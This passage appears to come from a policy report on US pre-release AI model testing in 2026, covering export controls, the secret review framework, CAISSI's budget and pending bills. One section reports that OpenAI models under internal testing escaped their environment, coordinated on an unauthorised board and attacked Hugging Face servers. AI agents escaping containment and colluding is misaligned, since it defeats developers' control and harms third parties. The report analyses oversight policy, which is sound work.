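Trump's order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of AI models. The government therefore can't use the order to block a release, even if its testers find something alarming. But the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

On 12 June the department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit over the order's secrecy, says that public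 access ended within 90 minutes and that the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The review is less voluntary than it looks, because a developer deciding whether to take part knows that the same government can take its product off the market in an afternoon. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance. But there is no clear public sign that officials have threatened anyone for declining, and developers have their own reasons to take part, such as learning about flaws early.

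Export controls are also a poor substitute for a power to approve releases. The Commerce Department acted when Fable 5 was already on sale. An approval rule would apply to every developer, and before customers depended on the product.

### What testing before release can and cannot catch

A flaw that testers find before release has not yet harmed any customers. The developer can still delay the product, strengthen its safeguards or restrict who gets it. If the model is open-weight, the developer can take these steps only before release.

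However, early testers may not see the product that customers will use, as happened to UK AISI with GPT-5.5. Even an unchanged model can become riskier when the developer connects it to email or a browser. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the two software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Only a test of the deployed system can show whether an update has reopened an old flaw, or whether the company notices a suspicious customer in time, as the GAO's test did.

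Time is another limit. Suppose that finding a certain bypass takes one person 600 days of work on average, with the same chance of success every day. Ten testers working throughout a 30-day review would do 300 days of work between them, so their chance of finding the bypass would be

1 − e^(−300/600) ≈ 0.39

If 1,000 users each spent a day looking for it after the release, the chance that at least one would find it is

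1 − e^(−1000/600) ≈ 0.81

In this example, the testers would probably miss the bypass and the users would probably find it. Doubling the review to 60 days would raise the testers' chance of finding it to 63%. Better access could help more. If seeing the output of the company's safety monitors made the testers four times as fast, their chance would be 86% within the original 30 days.

Some harm happens before either kind of test would normally begin. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy cites an investigation by the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. A review that starts 30 days before trusted partners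 receive a model could easily come too late to prevent such an attack. The government would have to examine models earlier, or inspect the systems that developers use to contain them.

### The halt to publication and the undisclosed framework

According to Gizmodo's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

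CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July despite the pause. One report is weak evidence of a policy, but CAISI had already been publishing more about Chinese models than about American ones.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, questioned the pause within weeks. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA. He also read the order as giving the NSA's director control over when to share assessments with developers and researchers. But the order provides for sharing assessments "as appropriate" and then gives the director "such a determination", which could refer to the sharing, the threshold for covered models, or both.

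Congress asked more questions in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. By then the agencies had finished designing the review. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of what the framework contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. Wang (2026) adds in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework.

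The framework is not classified, but an official said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios, as quoted by Protect Democracy.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part, what legal authority the government relied on, and how officials chose trusted partners. It did not ask for the classified benchmark. It sued on 1 September, and CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents. By early December there was no clear public sign that it had released the text.

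### The request about Britain's institute

In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials examine new models before UK AISI did. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the more practical reason that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

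The practical reason is somewhat persuasive. If a new model can find flaws in software that the American government uses, officials would want to repair them before more people get access to the model. But testing in sequence takes longer than testing at the same time. If a developer hands over a model 30 days before a fixed release date and American officials keep it for all 30, the British testers have no time to test it before release.

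The request could also have kept information from the public, because a delay to UK AISI's tests could have delayed its reports. UK AISI still publishes findings about American models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and is the main government source of such results now that CAISI no longer publishes its own.

The White House soon reversed its position. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

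### CAISSI's budget and leadership

By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. This is the centre's third name. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute.

CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. If the five largest developers each submitted a covered model every two months, there would be 30 reviews a year. If each review lasted 30 days, two or three would usually be under way at once. The whole budget would come to about $333,000 per review, but CAISSI also has to develop standards and test foreign models. The NSA has far more money, but outsiders can't tell how much of the testing it does without the framework's text.

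The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

The White House has taken a larger part in managing the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White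 House office.

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that a testing unit closer to the president could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because an influential unit can still come under political pressure. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing now that the centre has stopped publishing. Under the October plan, the centre's senior staff would also answer to one of the men who told it to stop publishing.

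### What secrecy protects

How much harm publication could do depends on what the government publishes:

| Information | What an attacker could gain | What other people could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A working attack | A method to use until the developer repairs the flaw | A way to check whether other products have the same flaw |
| The benchmark's tasks | Clues to software flaws that only the government knows about | The ability to repeat the test, though developers could also train for it |
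| Success rates for named products | A guide to the easiest product to misuse | A way to compare products and see whether repairs worked |
| The rules of the review | Very little | A way to check that the government treats companies equally |

Secrecy makes the most sense for working attacks and benchmark tasks. Publishing a task based on an unpatched flaw in widely used software would expose the flaw. Publishing a threshold would also show foreign governments which abilities American officials consider dangerous.

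Whether to publish success rates is harder to decide. By the time the FBI warned that intruders using ARTEX favoured DeepSeek's models, CAISI had already published how readily those models complied with malicious requests. Such reports may have helped the intruders choose. However, the intruders could have learned the same thing by trying the models for an afternoon, whereas a small business choosing a model to build on would struggle to repeat CAISI's tests.

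When the government publishes no results and companies announce only the good ones, the public also gets a skewed picture. Suppose the government reviews ten products and finds strong safeguards in five. The public hears of five successes and no failures, and customers of the other five products can't tell whether theirs failed or was never tested. Something like this happened when Anthropic relayed CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards.

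Budd argues that publication helps other defenders. CAISI's open findings help researchers and companies that build their own tests, but NIST's unpublished 2024 exercise did not.

The Associated Press story compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. The comparison is a weaker argument for publication than it seems, because attackers can use published AI flaws but not crash ratings. Computer security is a better model, since testers often give the owner time to repair a flaw before they publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic largely followed this practice with CAISI's findings in 2025, and the GAO published its main results without its methods.

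Protect Democracy notes that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, on the same day as the independent investigation. It argues that evaluators trying to prevent a similar attack can't know whether the government's review already tests for it, and may duplicate or contradict federal requirements.

The rules of the review are the hardest part to justify keeping secret. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how a developer applies for a review or how long it lasts. A developer might use the rules to keep a model just below the threshold, but the government has already shared the framework with a select group of AI companies, so secrecy mostly affects Congress, customers and those companies' smaller rivals. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy adds that the administration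 has retaliated against AI companies before and that the public should not trust it blindly. The group is a litigant and an opponent of the administration, but publishing the rules would help to settle whether its suspicion is fair.

### Proposals for outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes changes that would leave the benchmark classified. It argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, as independent assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

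These centres already have secure facilities and Pentagon contracts. They are independent of the AI industry because they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. They are less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. They could still catch technical errors, but they would have less freedom to contradict their sponsor in public.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. At present, rural hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software have no public way to find out whether they qualify for early access to a model. Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. A list of partners might help hackers looking for a way to reach an unreleased model, but NIST could publish the criteria without the names.

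Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a broader proposal in a letter to the White House on 13 October. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they want CAISSI to have enough money and expertise to keep up with the leading models. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that they also want CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to become federal testing sites. The sites would examine biological, chemical and hacking threats, and test whether models try to escape from their test environments. The senators also want security standards for the environments where companies train and test models. Such standards would address the weakness behind the Hugging Face attack.

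The proposal in their letter would open testing to universities and other qualified outsiders. Companies now choose most of their own independent testers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that OpenAI had invited the group to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that non-disclosure agreements restricted what its researchers could discuss. A government testing site could give access to outsiders the developer didn't choose, but the government would have to persuade or compel developers to supply the models.

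### The bills before Congress

Making testing before release compulsory would take a new law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The regulator could therefore act on a bad test result without resorting to export controls.

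The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the regulator stop a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet beforehand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under the current order, a developer can release its model when the 30 days run out, whatever the testers have found. Schiff's bill would make it wait for a decision, so with a budget like CAISI's, a shortage of testers could cause serious delays for safe products as well as dangerous ones.

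The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see how a model behaves while the company is still using it internally, before a review like the current one starts. But evaluators who work beside a company's engineers every day could grow reluctant to criticise them. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give companies a financial reason to find flaws that government testers had missed.

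Interest in Congress is somewhat bipartisan. On 19 November, House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose 26 founders include seven Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The group wants "targeted" measures that do not endanger innovation, and those measures may not include a power to block releases.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. To become law, it would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if the draft became law in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.
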